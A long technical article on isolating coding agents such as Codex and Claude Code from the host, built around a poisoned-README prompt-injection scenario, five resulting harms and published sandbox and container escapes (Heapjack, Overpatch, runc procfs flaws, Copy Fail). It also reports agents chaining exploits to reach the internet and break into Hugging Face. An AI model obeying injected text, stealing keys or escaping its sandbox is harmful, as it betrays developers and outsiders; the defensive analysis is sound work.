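# Containers, microVMs and separate machines as isolation for coding agents

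## How injected instructions do harm, and what isolation can limit

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands to complete a programming task. Developers commonly run the agent on their own work computer (the host), which also tends to hold their passwords, cloud keys and unpublished code. Isolation means giving the agent, or the commands it starts, access to only part of the host and of the network. Developers can isolate an agent with a container, a small virtual machine, a rented machine in a data centre, a second computer on the desk or restrictions that the vendor ships with the agent. How much isolation is worth the trouble depends on what an agent can do once someone other than its user starts steering it.

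### How a README becomes a command

The model usually does not run on the developer's computer. Wiesen, an engineer on the Codex team, explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that a program on the laptop, called the harness, manages a conversation between the user and a model in the cloud. Some of the model's replies are requests for local actions, such as reading a file, running the tests or creating a Git branch. The harness carries out the action and sends the result back. The AI Engineer's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, written for newcomers, describes the loop this creates when a test fails. The agent reads the relevant files, edits the code, runs the test and reads the failure, then tries again until the test passes.

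The security risk from those commands depends on whose permissions they run with. Wiesen writes that Codex runs with a real user's permissions by default and can do everything that user can do. Without further restrictions, the operating system checks a command the model wrote the same way it checks one the developer typed.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *GPT-5-Codex system card*, from September 2025, warns that such instructions can override system-level directives, and that web search exposes the model to untrusted text from websites in addition to any in the user's code. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, by Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of the security company Pillar Security, lists READMEs, issues, code comments, dependencies and logs among the untrusted material that agents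 routinely process.

A developer might clone an unfamiliar repository and ask an agent to fix a failing test. Among the setup notes in the README is a paragraph telling coding agents to run a script before the tests. When the model requests the README, the harness adds the file's text to the same conversation as the developer's request. Labels mark which text came from the user, but the model learned to follow those labels in training, and no program enforces them. If the model takes the paragraph for a legitimate step, it replies with the command, and the harness runs the stranger's script under the developer's account.

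Isolation affects only the last step of that sequence. The same injected paragraph can fool a model whether its commands run in a locked-down virtual machine or on a bare laptop, but isolation limits what the script can reach once it starts. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) calls this "containment, not prevention" and treats the sandbox as the last layer of defence.

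### Five harms

The script might first look for secrets outside the project. Many developers keep a cloud key in a plain file in their home directory. Fixing a test does not require that file, but without isolation the script can read it because the developer's account can. Limits on writing don't prevent this because, as Cohen and Fogel point out, an agent can print a credential file to its own output. That output goes back to the model. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide for Claude Code users, states that the files Claude reads are sent to Anthropic or another configured provider with or without a sandbox. The provider is not the attacker, but once a key has entered the conversation, every later command the model writes can use it.

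Injected instructions can also make an agent send data out. One web request is enough to carry a key, or the source code, to a server the attacker controls. Hiding the home directory protects the key, but not the source code, which the agent must read to do its job. Only limiting network access can keep the agent from sending that out. The blog post shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) points out that code that cannot escape a virtual machine can still send every secret it can read over an open connection. The usual remedy is an egress allowlist, a list of the only outside addresses the environment may contact. GitLab, which ships a sandbox for its own agents, warns that every service on the list adds to the agent's reach, because an agent that takes over one of those services can use its network access.

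A slower attack goes through the project itself. The agent has to be able to edit the project folder, its workspace, and the developer has to be able to use the result. The script changes a build step, a dependency or an editor setting, and the planted code does nothing until the developer opens the project or runs the build on the host. There it runs with full rights, outside any restriction. Cohen and colleagues state the general rule that an agent's reach includes everything it can write that the host later trusts. This harm is hard for isolation to prevent because the edit that plants the code looks like the edits the developer asked for.

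The developer may also have deliberately given the agent some access, such as a token for pushing to the team's repository or publishing to a package registry. The script can use that access to push a backdoor or publish a poisoned release without having to steal anything. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes the problem from a vendor's perspective: agents often need private services but can't be fully trusted with raw credentials. Cloudflare uses a form of credential proxy, a program outside the isolated environment that adds the credential to outgoing requests so that the agent can use it without reading it. This prevents an attacker from copying the credential and using it later, but during the session a fooled agent can still make any request the proxy will authenticate.

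Finally, the script can try to break out of the isolation through a flaw in the software that enforces it. This always requires such a flaw, whereas the other four can succeed with access that somebody left open or granted. A successful breakout is the worst outcome, because it can put everything on the host back within reach.

### Whether a command runs, and what it can touch

Most agents also ask for permission before running commands such as the script from the README. The harness shows the developer the command and waits for approval. Anthropic's guide explains that permission settings determine whether an action runs and whether the user sees a prompt first, while isolation restricts what a command can access once it runs. If the developer mistakenly approves the script on a machine with no isolation, it can do everything described above. In an isolated environment, the script can access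 only what that environment contains.

Permission prompts work only as well as users pay attention to them. In September 2025, Codex users on Windows could either approve nearly every command, including reads, or turn on a mode that ran everything without asking. Without prompts, isolation is the only protection left, which is why Anthropic tells people who use Claude Code's flag for skipping permission prompts to always run those sessions inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. Claude Code's auto mode is a middle option in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic classes auto mode, like permission prompts, as a control on individual actions, and says an isolation boundary still adds protection.

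Permission rules can also weaken isolation. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows rules that let common harmless commands, such as viewing a pull request on GitHub, run outside the sandbox without approval. Such a rule removes the isolation for every command it matches, so a mistake in it can let a harmful command run outside the sandbox.

Requiring permission is more useful than isolation against the misuse of granted access, because a person looking at a push might recognize that it is unwanted, which isolation cannot do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for calls to connected apps when the tool labels the action as destructive. This protection depends on the tool's maker having applied the label.

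### Two boundaries

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, gives a useful map of what isolation has to hold. Dimitrios Prasakis, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a virtual-machine sandbox for Macs after an informal survey in which only 26 of 68 users of coding agents ran one. His design treats the agent as the adversary, with full privileges inside its sandbox, and does not care whether an injection or the model's own error turned it hostile. Two boundaries surround it:

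- The south boundary lies between the agent and the host. It protects the host's running system and the files that the user has not shared with the sandbox.
- The north boundary lies between the agent and every other machine, on the internet or the local network. It protects the data inside the sandbox from theft, and it protects outsiders from the agent.

Prasakis illustrates the danger to outsiders with a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents exploited a series of vulnerabilities to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

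Reading the cloud key in the home directory breaches the south boundary if the key is outside the sandbox. If the developer has shared the whole home directory with the sandbox, no boundary protects the key. Sending the source code to a stranger's server breaches the north boundary. The altered build step breaches the south boundary through the shared project folder, which the developer opened on purpose. The script is allowed to write there, and the breach happens when the host runs what it wrote. Breaking out of the sandbox is an attack on the boundary itself, usually the south one, though the Hugging Face case shows that the north, or network, boundary can fail too.

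Misusing the repository token breaches neither boundary. The push does cross the north boundary, but it goes to an address on the allowlist, with a valid token, over a connection the developer set up for pushing code. Part of the north boundary's purpose is to protect outsiders, and a backdoor in a public package harms many of them. But a filter that checks only destinations can't tell a good push from a bad one, because both go to the same place. A narrower grant does limit this harm, for example a token that can open a pull request but cannot merge it.

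For developer laptops, shayon.dev assumes an agent that is mostly helpful and occasionally careless, and concludes that guardrails against common mistakes are appropriate. That is usually a fair description of an agent, but it fits the poisoned README badly, because the commands then come from someone who wants the key and may know how the guardrails work.

### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

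The kinds of isolation differ technically mainly in how much of the host system the agent's commands still use, especially its kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory, network and devices. Programs reach it through system calls. Linux has roughly 340 of them, according to shayon.dev, with tens of millions of lines of code behind them. A bug in any part of that code that a hostile program can reach may give the program control of the machine.

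A built-in sandbox shares the most with the host. A coding agent's vendor ships it with the agent, and the host's operating system enforces its restrictions on the commands the agent runs. Those commands use the host's kernel, installed tools and real files, except where the rules forbid it. Wiesen explains that in Codex, the operating system launches each command with reduced permissions, and every process the command starts inherits them. The mechanisms are Seatbelt on macOS and seccomp or bubblewrap on Linux.

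A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, the network and other processes but shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. If the script from the README ran in a container, it would see a different file system, without the developer's home directory unless someone had shared it. On Linux, a kernel feature called namespaces provides this separate view. According to shayon.dev, namespaces limit what processes can see but don't protect against an attack on the kernel that maintains them. Docker, the most familiar container software, also blocks 40 to 50 system calls by default, but the rest still reach the shared kernel. In January 2024, a flaw in runc, the standard tool for starting containers, let containers reach the host's files through a file handle that runc had failed to close. Three more runc flaws followed in 2025. On a Mac, Docker runs containers inside a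 Linux virtual machine, so they share that machine's kernel, not the Mac's.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel and few virtual devices, made to start quickly. The script's system calls go to this guest kernel. If the script exploits a bug in the kernel and takes over the guest, it still controls only the guest, because the processor keeps it out of the host's memory. The host shares its physical hardware, plus any folder or network connection the user passes through. Amazon's Firecracker is the best-known program for running microVMs, and several commercial services for hosting agents use the same kind of isolation.

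In everyday usage, "hypervisor" covers all the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart from the host and from each other. On Linux, shayon.dev explains, the hypervisor is strictly the part of the host's kernel that manages the processor's virtualization features, while a separate program, the virtual machine monitor, allocates memory and imitates devices such as disks. To escape a microVM, an attacker needs a flaw in one of the two or in the processor. Such flaws exist but are rare, and an attacker has far less code to search for them than in a full kernel.

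Sharing less with the host does not always make an isolation method safer. Prasakis accepts that containers isolate less strongly than microVMs, but he declines to rank Seatbelt against a microVM without first specifying the threat, because Seatbelt shares the host's kernel yet applies a detailed policy from within it. The ranking also mostly concerns how hard it is to break out. Cohen and Fogel argue that a microVM with a developer's Amazon cloud credentials inside is not meaningfully more secure than a container with the same credentials. They are right if the attacker wants to use those credentials, since a malicious script can read them in either place without breaking out. The microVM's separate kernel still helps against an attacker who wants the rest of the laptop.

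## The built-in sandboxes of Codex and Claude Code

Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code users have to turn it on themselves. A container or virtual machine either replaces the built-in sandbox or surrounds it, so the value of adding one depends on how much the built-in sandbox already blocks.

### What Codex permits by default

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the reasons for Codex's defaults. In a project under version control, commands can write anywhere in the workspace except a few folders, so the agent can edit code without asking about every change. One protected folder is .git, which holds the project's history and any hooks, the scripts that Git runs automatically at moments such as a commit. If the agent could edit a hook, it could plant a command that runs at the developer's next commit. Another is .codex, which holds Codex's settings, where the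 agent could otherwise loosen its own restrictions. OpenAI's documentation also lists .agents as protected and counts temporary directories such as /tmp as part of the writable workspace.

Commands can read nearly everything the user can. Compilers and build tools need libraries and configuration files from all over the machine, so OpenAI judged that limiting reads to the project would break many ordinary workflows. It acknowledges that commands may therefore be able to read API keys stored in files elsewhere on the machine.

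Commands have no network access, so they can't upload data directly, even data they are allowed to read. They also can't download dependencies unless the developer grants more access.

The read and network defaults depend on each other. Letting a command read a cloud key is tolerable if the command can't send the key anywhere, so turning on network access makes the broad read access more dangerous. A developer can easily do this carelessly, because the setting that turns on network access leaves it unrestricted. A separate setting, off by default, sends the traffic through a proxy that enforces an egress allowlist.

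With both settings on, commands can reach only the outside addresses that the developer has added, and a rule that blocks a domain overrides any rule that allows it. Commands cannot reach addresses on the developer's own machine or private network without a specific exception. Codex looks up each hostname before connecting and refuses it if it leads to a private address. An attacker who controls the name can change its address between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI enforces a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

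Codex has a separate setting for web search. By default, it searches an index that OpenAI maintains and does not fetch live pages. This makes the agent less likely to read a page that an attacker has recently planted, though OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

When a command needs to write outside the workspace or use the network, Codex asks for approval from the developer, or from a second model if the developer has chosen that. Codex recommends starting in read-only mode in a folder without version control, where a bad edit is harder to undo.

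### How macOS and Linux enforce the limits

On a Mac, Codex starts each command through a system program called sandbox-exec and passes it a profile, a list of rules for Seatbelt. The operating system then refuses any write or connection that the profile doesn't allow. Codex generates the profile itself, so its engineers can change the rules easily.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents, including Codex, as of July 2026. It found that on Linux, Codex runs commands using bubblewrap, a small tool that sets up namespaces. Bubblewrap mounts the host's entire file system as read-only, then mounts the workspace over it as writable. Each command also gets its own network namespace, with no outside connection, and its own list of processes. Seccomp filters the system calls the command can make.

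Codex's Linux sandbox is closely related to a container and uses the same kernel features. However, it exposes the developer's own disk and blocks writes to most of it, whereas a container starts with a separate file system. Code in the sandbox can therefore still read the cloud key in the home directory.

### A new design for Windows

Windows offered nothing that OpenAI considered suitable. Wiesen describes three candidates that his team rejected:

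- AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, provides a real boundary enforced by the operating system, but it suits applications that know in advance what they will need. Codex starts shells, Git, Python, package managers and whatever else the model decides to use.
- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. Wiesen calls it a much stronger box. But Codex needs the user's actual project and tools, so the team would have had to set up each new desktop and build a bridge to the host. Windows Home also lacks the feature.
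- Integrity levels let Windows stop less trusted processes from writing to more trusted files. To use them, Codex would have had to mark the project as low-trust, and then any other low-trust process on the machine could have written there too.

The team's first prototype needed no administrator rights and worked well for files. It created an artificial identity that was allowed to write in the workspace but denied write access to folders such as .git. Codex then launched commands with a token that makes Windows check every write twice. Both the real user and at least one identity on a short list attached to the token must have permission.

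The prototype restricted network access poorly. Using Windows Firewall generally requires administrator rights, so the prototype instead set environment variables that pointed network tools at a dead address, and placed dummy SSH programs where the system would find them before the real ones. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open a connection directly. A hostile script would do that, and so would some harmless programs with their own networking code.

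Windows could not apply a firewall rule to the artificial identity, and a rule against python.exe would also have blocked the developer's own use of Python. OpenAI therefore accepted the need for administrator rights and had Codex create two new Windows accounts at setup. Each sandboxed command runs under one of these accounts. Firewall rules block all outbound traffic from one account and do not restrict the other. OpenAI's documentation still lists the first design as an option, called "unelevated", so a Windows user's protection against data theft depends on which version is running.

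By default, Windows stops one user from reading another's profile folder, so a command running under one of the new sandbox accounts could not have read the developer's home directory or any cloud keys in it. But many simple file reads would also have failed. To keep ordinary tools working, OpenAI wanted the sandbox to read whatever the real user could, so the setup program grants the sandbox accounts access to the developer's profile, including any keys stored there.

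### Claude Code's two sandboxes

Claude Code users can turn on the sandboxed Bash tool with the /sandbox command. It applies operating-system restrictions to the shell commands Claude runs and to any processes those commands start. It does not work on native Windows, so Anthropic recommends running it inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux or using a container or virtual machine instead.

Much of a session runs outside this sandbox. Claude's tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run within the Claude Code program. Since these tools don't start arbitrary code, Anthropic relies on permission rules to control which paths and domains they can reach. Hooks (commands the user has set to run at certain points in a session) and MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to outside services and data) run on the host without restriction. If an injected instruction leads Claude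 to misuse an MCP server, the Bash sandbox doesn't limit what that server does. Anthropic says the Bash sandbox alone is not sufficient for unattended work.

The sandbox runtime, a separate package that Anthropic still labels a beta research preview, closes these gaps by wrapping the entire Claude Code process in Seatbelt or bubblewrap. File tools, hooks and MCP servers are then subject to the same limits as shell commands. By default, Claude has no network access and can write to only a few of its own folders, so it can do little until the developer writes a settings file. That file must allow writes to the project folder and Claude Code's configuration, and access to the domains the session needs, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's instructions list write and network permissions to grant but no read permissions, which suggests reads are as open as in Codex.

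Allowing only certain domains requires a proxy, because Seatbelt and namespaces don't filter traffic by domain name. Typically, the sandbox blocks direct connections, and the process sends its requests to a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards only those for domains on the allowlist. On Linux the runtime depends on socat, a utility that relays data between two connections and so can carry these requests out of the sandbox.

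The runtime also protects some project files that could later run code on the host, including Git hooks and configuration, shell startup files, and the file that lists which MCP servers Claude Code should start. On a Mac, it checks each write as it happens, so the protection extends to repositories created during the session. On Linux, it lists the protected files only once, at launch, so if the agent later clones another repository, that repository's hooks are unprotected. Anthropic advises users to review whatever the session created.

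A second gap is Claude Code's configuration folder, which must be writable for the program to work. Unless the developer blocks writes to its sensitive parts, a hijacked session can add a hook or an MCP server there, which Claude Code will run outside the sandbox the next time it starts.

### The five harms under the defaults

Under Codex's default settings, the stranger's script from the README can read the cloud key in the home directory and print it, which puts the key into the conversation with the model.

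Sending the key to the attacker is harder because a direct upload fails with the network off. But the model can request network access, and a developer who expects the tests to download something might well approve. The script could also write the key into a project file, disguised as test data, which the developer might later push to a public repository. Blocking the network doesn't prevent this because the developer uploads the file.

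OpenAI gives an example of the third harm, planting code that runs later on the host. Many JavaScript projects keep a copy of Prettier, a code formatter, in the node_modules folder. This folder is inside the workspace, so a sandboxed command can alter Prettier. Git commonly ignores the folder, so the change might not appear when the developer lists modified files. Many editors run the formatter whenever the developer saves a file, which would execute the altered copy outside the sandbox, with the developer's full rights and an open network. The planted code could then fetch the cloud key and upload it.

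This example also shows the limits of protecting particular folders. Codex can make .git and .codex read-only because an agent rarely needs to change them, but an agent's ordinary work includes installing and updating packages in node_modules and editing build scripts and tests.

Codex's defaults are fairly good at preventing the misuse of granted access. The script may find a token for the team's repository, but it can't push without a network. It also can't make a commit in the project without approval, because a commit writes to .git. Rules that let chosen commands run outside the sandbox weaken this protection, as do connected apps that act on the developer's behalf.

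The fifth harm is breaking out of the sandbox. An attacker can look for flaws in the host's kernel, which sandboxed commands share with the rest of the system, or in the parts of Codex that run outside the sandbox.

Claude Code has no sandbox by default, so once the developer approves the script, it can do anything the developer can. The Bash sandbox restricts the script, but the README can also contain instructions for the model to read the key with Claude's file tool and send it with the web tool. Only permission rules restrict those two tools. Running Claude Code in the runtime sandboxes them as well, which brings the protection close to that of Codex if the developer keeps the list of domains short. The formatter attack works there too, because the project is writable.

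### Published escapes

Researchers at the company Accomplish found two ways to escape the Codex sandbox, according to IlSoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host*. The first, Heapjack, affected a component of the Codex desktop app that runs JavaScript. Trusted and untrusted code ran in separate contexts but shared an area of memory that held the secret used to mark requests as trusted. Untrusted code that obtained the secret could get a process outside the sandbox to act for it. The researchers used the flaw to launch applications on the host, even when Codex was in read-only mode.

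The second flaw, Overpatch, was in the file-editing tool in the command-line version of Codex. The tool derived the agent's write permission from the path given in the edit, so the agent could widen its writable area as far as the root of the disk. It could then, without triggering an approval prompt, alter a file in the developer's home directory that runs whenever a new terminal opens. According to Accomplish, OpenAI fixed both flaws within eight days of hearing about them.

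GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) describes an earlier, similar flaw in which Codex could treat a working directory chosen by the model as the writable area, even if it lay outside the user's project. The network block still held, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.39.0. In both this case and Overpatch, the model's output helped set the limits on what the model could do.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code handled symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another location. A sandboxed command could create a link in the workspace that pointed outside it. When Claude Code's own unsandboxed process later wrote to that path, it followed the link without asking the user. Neither process could write outside the workspace on its own, but together they could write almost anywhere. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), notes that reliable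 exploitation required a prompt injection and that users with automatic updates have already received the fix, version 2.1.64. The advisories give no date for the original report, so it isn't clear how long the fix took. Three months later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) described another escape, in which Claude Code's handling of Git's extra working copies let an attacker overwrite files in the home directory.

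Repairs have not always been as quick as those for Heapjack and Overpatch. On 24 February 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports software flaws to vendors, told OpenAI about a different escape through Codex's JavaScript environment. The flaw was still unpatched two months later, when the programme published *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026), which attributed it to poor isolation of the sandboxed code.

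Running the whole agent in a container would probably have confined Heapjack, Overpatch and CVE-2026-39861 to that container. With Heapjack, the process that carried out the forged requests would have been inside the container. With Overpatch, the root of the disk would have been the container's root, and the startup file would have belonged to a terminal in the container. With CVE-2026-39861, the link out of the workspace would have led elsewhere in the container's file system. In all three cases, the attacker could still have reached any folder the developer had shared with the container, and any credentials kept there.

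All three flaws were in the agent program and its helpers, not the kernel, so a microVM would have added little over a container, which separates those programs from the host's files about as well. Running the entire agent inside matters more than choosing between the two. If only the commands had run in a container while Codex or Claude Code stayed on the host, Heapjack could still have reached a trusted process there, and Claude Code could still have followed a bad link in the shared project.

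### The case for building it this way

OpenAI's main argument for restricting commands in place is that the developer's laptop is already the right environment. Many developers have set up their machines over years and change them whenever they like. Reproducing such a setup in a Docker container takes work, and some workflows depend on tools that run only on the host. The same concern led Wiesen's team to reject Windows Sandbox even though it isolates more strongly.

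This argument is about security as well as convenience, because a sandbox protects only the people who use it. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than half of the users ran their agents in any sandbox. Codex applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode. Mac users don't have to install anything, and Linux users are asked to install only bubblewrap. For someone who would never have built a container, the sandbox blocks uploads that would otherwise have gone through.

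Built-in sandboxes also reduce the number of approval prompts. An agent that can run tests and edit files inside enforced limits doesn't need to ask about each command, so users are more likely to read the remaining prompts properly. OpenAI presents sandboxing as a clearer basis for trust, since the user relies on enforced limits and not only on the agent's intentions.

The built-in sandboxes also have the advantage that their rules can be precise. A container usually gets write access to the whole shared project, including Git hooks, and Docker gives containers network access unless someone restricts it. Codex's defaults are stricter on both points, so Codex with its default settings is safer than a quickly set up container against an attacker who wants to upload source code or plant a Git hook.

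Most coding agents have nothing comparable. Of the eleven that Barbaste and colleagues studied, only Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code provide a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and Claude Code's is opt-in. The other eight rely on other controls:

| Agent | What it relies on |
| :- | :- |
| Hermes | Pattern checks on commands and scans for injected text; isolation only if the user chooses a separate backend |
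| OpenCode | Rules based on parsing each command; most actions inside the project run without asking |
| Mistral Vibe | Permission rules, user-written hooks and prompts |
| Pi | A check on whether to trust a project's configuration; isolation only through extensions |
| OpenHands | Risk ratings for each action, with confirmation for risky ones |
| OpenClaw | Authorization scopes and approval gates |
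| Aider | An optional confirmation mode |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Limits on steps, cost and time, with an optional confirmation mode |

Some agents lack a native sandbox partly because building one is a lot of work. Barbaste and colleagues found that it takes many thousands of lines of code. But they also found that an agent's size doesn't explain whether it has one, since Hermes and OpenCode are among the largest agents in the study and have none.

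Pi's developers argue in their documentation that a partial sandbox inside the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This objection has some force against Claude Code's Bash sandbox, because a user who types /sandbox could reasonably assume that it covers the whole session. It has less force against Codex, because its sandbox is on from the start and OpenAI has published an example of how to get around it. Even a partial sandbox stops some attacks, whereas Pi's built-in tools run with all of the user's permissions, so the README's script could upload the key on its first attempt.

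OpenAI's answer to the formatter attack is the weaker part of its case. OpenAI relies on training to keep the model from abusing whatever the sandbox leaves open. This is a reasonable answer to a model that makes mistakes, but it is much less reassuring against prompt injection, because training has already failed to stop an injected agent that is rewriting Prettier.

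## Dev containers

A dev container moves the developer's tools off the host along with the agent. The project's devcontainer.json file defines a Docker container with whatever the project needs. The developer still edits files in an editor on the host, such as VS Code, but the terminal, language servers and build tools run inside the container, according to Anthropic's *Development containers*. The format is meant to give every engineer on a team the same environment, so how well a dev container protects the host depends on the settings its author chose.

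### Anthropic's reference container

Anthropic publishes an example dev container in Claude Code's repository. One file sets the shared folders and permissions, another installs Claude Code and other tools, and a script sets up a firewall. Anthropic describes the container as a working example, not a maintained product.

The container shares the project folder with the host, so an edit on either side appears on the other immediately. The rest of the developer's home directory stays outside the container. Anthropic advises against adding SSH keys or cloud credential files to it, and recommends tokens that expire soon or work for only one repository.

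Claude Code runs as an ordinary user called node. It refuses to start as root if the developer has turned off permission prompts.

Claude Code keeps its login token, settings and session history in the folder ~/.claude. Docker normally discards that folder when the developer rebuilds the container, so the example keeps it in a volume, a storage area that Docker manages. Each project gets its own volume. If projects shared one, hostile code in one project could read the session history of the others, or add a hook that Claude Code would run in the next project the developer opened.

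Linux divides the powers of root into capabilities, and Docker withholds many of them from containers. The example grants two extra capabilities, NET_ADMIN and NET_RAW, because the firewall script needs them to change the container's network rules. The script then works through these steps:

1. It clears the existing rules, keeping only the ones Docker needs for looking up domain names.
2. It allows name lookups, SSH connections and traffic within the container.
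3. It downloads GitHub's published address ranges and looks up the current addresses of a short list of other domains, including Anthropic's API and the npm package registry. These form the egress allowlist.
4. It allows traffic to the local Docker network and rejects everything else.
5. It checks that example.com is unreachable and that GitHub still works.

The second step leaves a large gap. Anthropic has acknowledged that the firewall permits outbound DNS and SSH. The script's SSH rule allows connections to port 22 on any server, so an attacker who runs one can receive the source code directly. Code can also send out small amounts of data, such as a key, in DNS lookups for a domain the attacker owns.

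The allowlist also goes out of date, because the script looks up addresses only when it runs. OpenAI provides a similar firewall for Codex but calls it a starting point, and tells anyone who depends on it to add regular address refreshes and protection against DNS rebinding. *Containerized Development* explains that OpenAI's version blocks IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, so that traffic can't use it to bypass the allowlist. Anthropic's script sets rules only for the older system, IPv4, so traffic can bypass the allowlist wherever Docker's network has IPv6 turned on.

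Many developers who run Claude Code in a dev container may have no firewall, because Anthropic also offers Claude Code as an add-on that doesn't require the firewall script or the extra capabilities. Installing the add-on takes a few lines in an existing devcontainer.json.

### Trail of Bits' container for audits

Trail of Bits, a security company, built a container for auditing clients' code. The company's *Claude Code in a devcontainer* lists exploring untrusted repositories among the container's purposes. The container starts Claude Code with permission prompts turned off because the company treats the container itself as the sandbox.

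It takes the developer's Git identity file and the .devcontainer folder from the host, both read-only. Making the folder read-only is a valuable precaution because the folder determines what the container can access. An injected agent that could edit it might add the developer's whole home directory to the list of shared folders and gain access to it at the next rebuild. In Anthropic's example, the folder is part of the writable workspace. Companies that put their Claude Code policy in the Dockerfile have the same problem because, as Anthropic points out, anyone who can write to the repository can remove the policy.

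Three volumes survive a rebuild. They hold the command history, Claude's configuration and login, and the login for GitHub's command-line tool.

The container has full outbound network access by default. Trail of Bits suggests adding firewall rules when reviewing code that may have malicious dependencies, and gives an example that allows connections to Anthropic, GitHub and the main package registries. However, the container's user, vscode, can become root without a password, so an injected script can use sudo to delete the rules, just as the developer used it to add them. The rules will stop a careless program, but stopping a hostile one requires either a restriction outside the container or running the program as a user who can't become root.

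### What the shared kernel leaves exposed

Docker combines namespaces and a seccomp filter with other kernel features, including control groups and, on many Linux systems, AppArmor or SELinux. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a container can use, which stops a runaway test from freezing the laptop but does not protect secrets. AppArmor and SELinux further restrict what the container's processes may do.

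The host's kernel enforces all of these limits, and runc sets them up when a container starts, so an attacker can escape through a bug in either.

The three runc flaws of 2025 show how an error in that setup lets an attacker out. Linux presents many kernel settings as files under /proc, and some of them affect the whole machine. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains that runc hides such files by placing the container's empty device, /dev/null, over them. In one flaw, if an attacker replaces /dev/null with a link to another of these files at the right moment, runc makes that file writable instead. One such file names the program that the kernel runs after a crash, outside the container and with full privileges, so an attacker who can change the name can take over the host. The other two flaws also let an attacker make runc give access to these files or write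 to them itself, and one can be used to disable the AppArmor or SELinux check as well.

The runc maintainers fixed the flaws in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Exploiting them requires control over how a container starts, so a script running in an ordinary container can't do it alone. But Sarai notes that a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building a container, is enough. A stranger's repository can include a Dockerfile, and a prompt-injected agent can edit the one in the workspace. The attack would then begin when the developer rebuilt the dev container.

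Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026, doesn't require a rebuild. Docker (2026) explains that it lets an unprivileged program alter the page cache, the kernel's copies of files in memory. The host and its containers share that cache, so if a hostile script changes a file in memory, every other program using that file gets the altered version. Code in a container with default settings could exploit the flaw on any unpatched kernel released since 2017. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) reported a working exploit in the wild on 1 May.

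The proper fix is a kernel update, but many Linux distributions didn't have one ready. Docker instead changed its default restrictions to block the kernel feature that the exploit uses. Its first attempt, a stricter seccomp filter, cut off network access for many 32-bit programs. The next release, 29.4.3, moved much of the blocking to AppArmor and SELinux. According to Docker, Ubuntu still had no kernel patch on 27 May.

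On 27 August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added another flaw like Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. Smith (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape* that code running in a container can use it to gain root access on the host. On Linux, how well a dev container protects the host therefore depends a good deal on how quickly the developer installs updates.

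### Docker Desktop's virtual machine

Mac users are less exposed to kernel flaws because Docker Desktop runs their containers inside a Linux virtual machine. Colima, an alternative for which Trail of Bits provides setup commands, does the same. A script that used Copy Fail to take over the kernel would control that virtual machine, not macOS.

This makes a dev container on a Mac somewhat like a microVM, but all the developer's containers share one virtual machine. An attacker who controls that virtual machine can reach other projects' volumes, including the Claude logins stored in them, and any host folders the virtual machine can access.

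Docker Desktop also connects the virtual machine to the host, and that connection can have flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9074* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one that let any container send commands over an internal network address to the Docker Engine, the service that creates and controls containers. The container could then start new containers and, on some Windows setups, mount the host's drive. Docker fixed the flaw in August 2025, in Docker Desktop 4.44.3.

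The separate kernel didn't help here because the attacker was using the engine's legitimate access to host files. Anthropic's firewall would probably have blocked the request, since the engine's usual address is outside the networks the firewall normally allows. Trail of Bits' container would not have blocked it, because its network is open.

Copying a file out of a container was also risky until August 2026, when Docker fixed a flaw in its copy command. A malicious container could use the flaw to overwrite files elsewhere on the host, according to *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality*. As with the symbolic-link flaw in Claude Code, a trusted program on the host wrote to a place that untrusted code had chosen.

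### Whether to open untrusted code in a dev container

Anthropic warns that when permission prompts are off, a dev container does not stop a malicious project from stealing anything inside it, including the Claude login in ~/.claude. It tells developers to use dev containers only with repositories they trust, and to monitor what Claude does. OpenAI gives almost the same warning about Codex. Trail of Bits recommends its container for untrusted repositories, even though the container has an open network, a user who can become root, and no permission prompts.

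The two companies are trying to protect different things, which helps explain their recommendations. Trail of Bits says its container avoids risk to the host system but is not complete sandboxing, and it lists the network among the things left open. Anthropic's warning is about what is inside the container. An auditor who opens a stranger's project in a new container may have little in it to lose, because the code came from outside and the container is easy to delete. An ordinary developer's container holds an employer's source code, and perhaps a cloud key passed in so that Claude Code could reach its model.

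The intended users also differ. Trail of Bits wrote its instructions for security audits, and an auditor is more likely to know when to restrict the network. Anthropic advises every Claude Code user, and as the vendor it has more reason to be careful about what it promises. Neither company gives these reasons for its recommendation.

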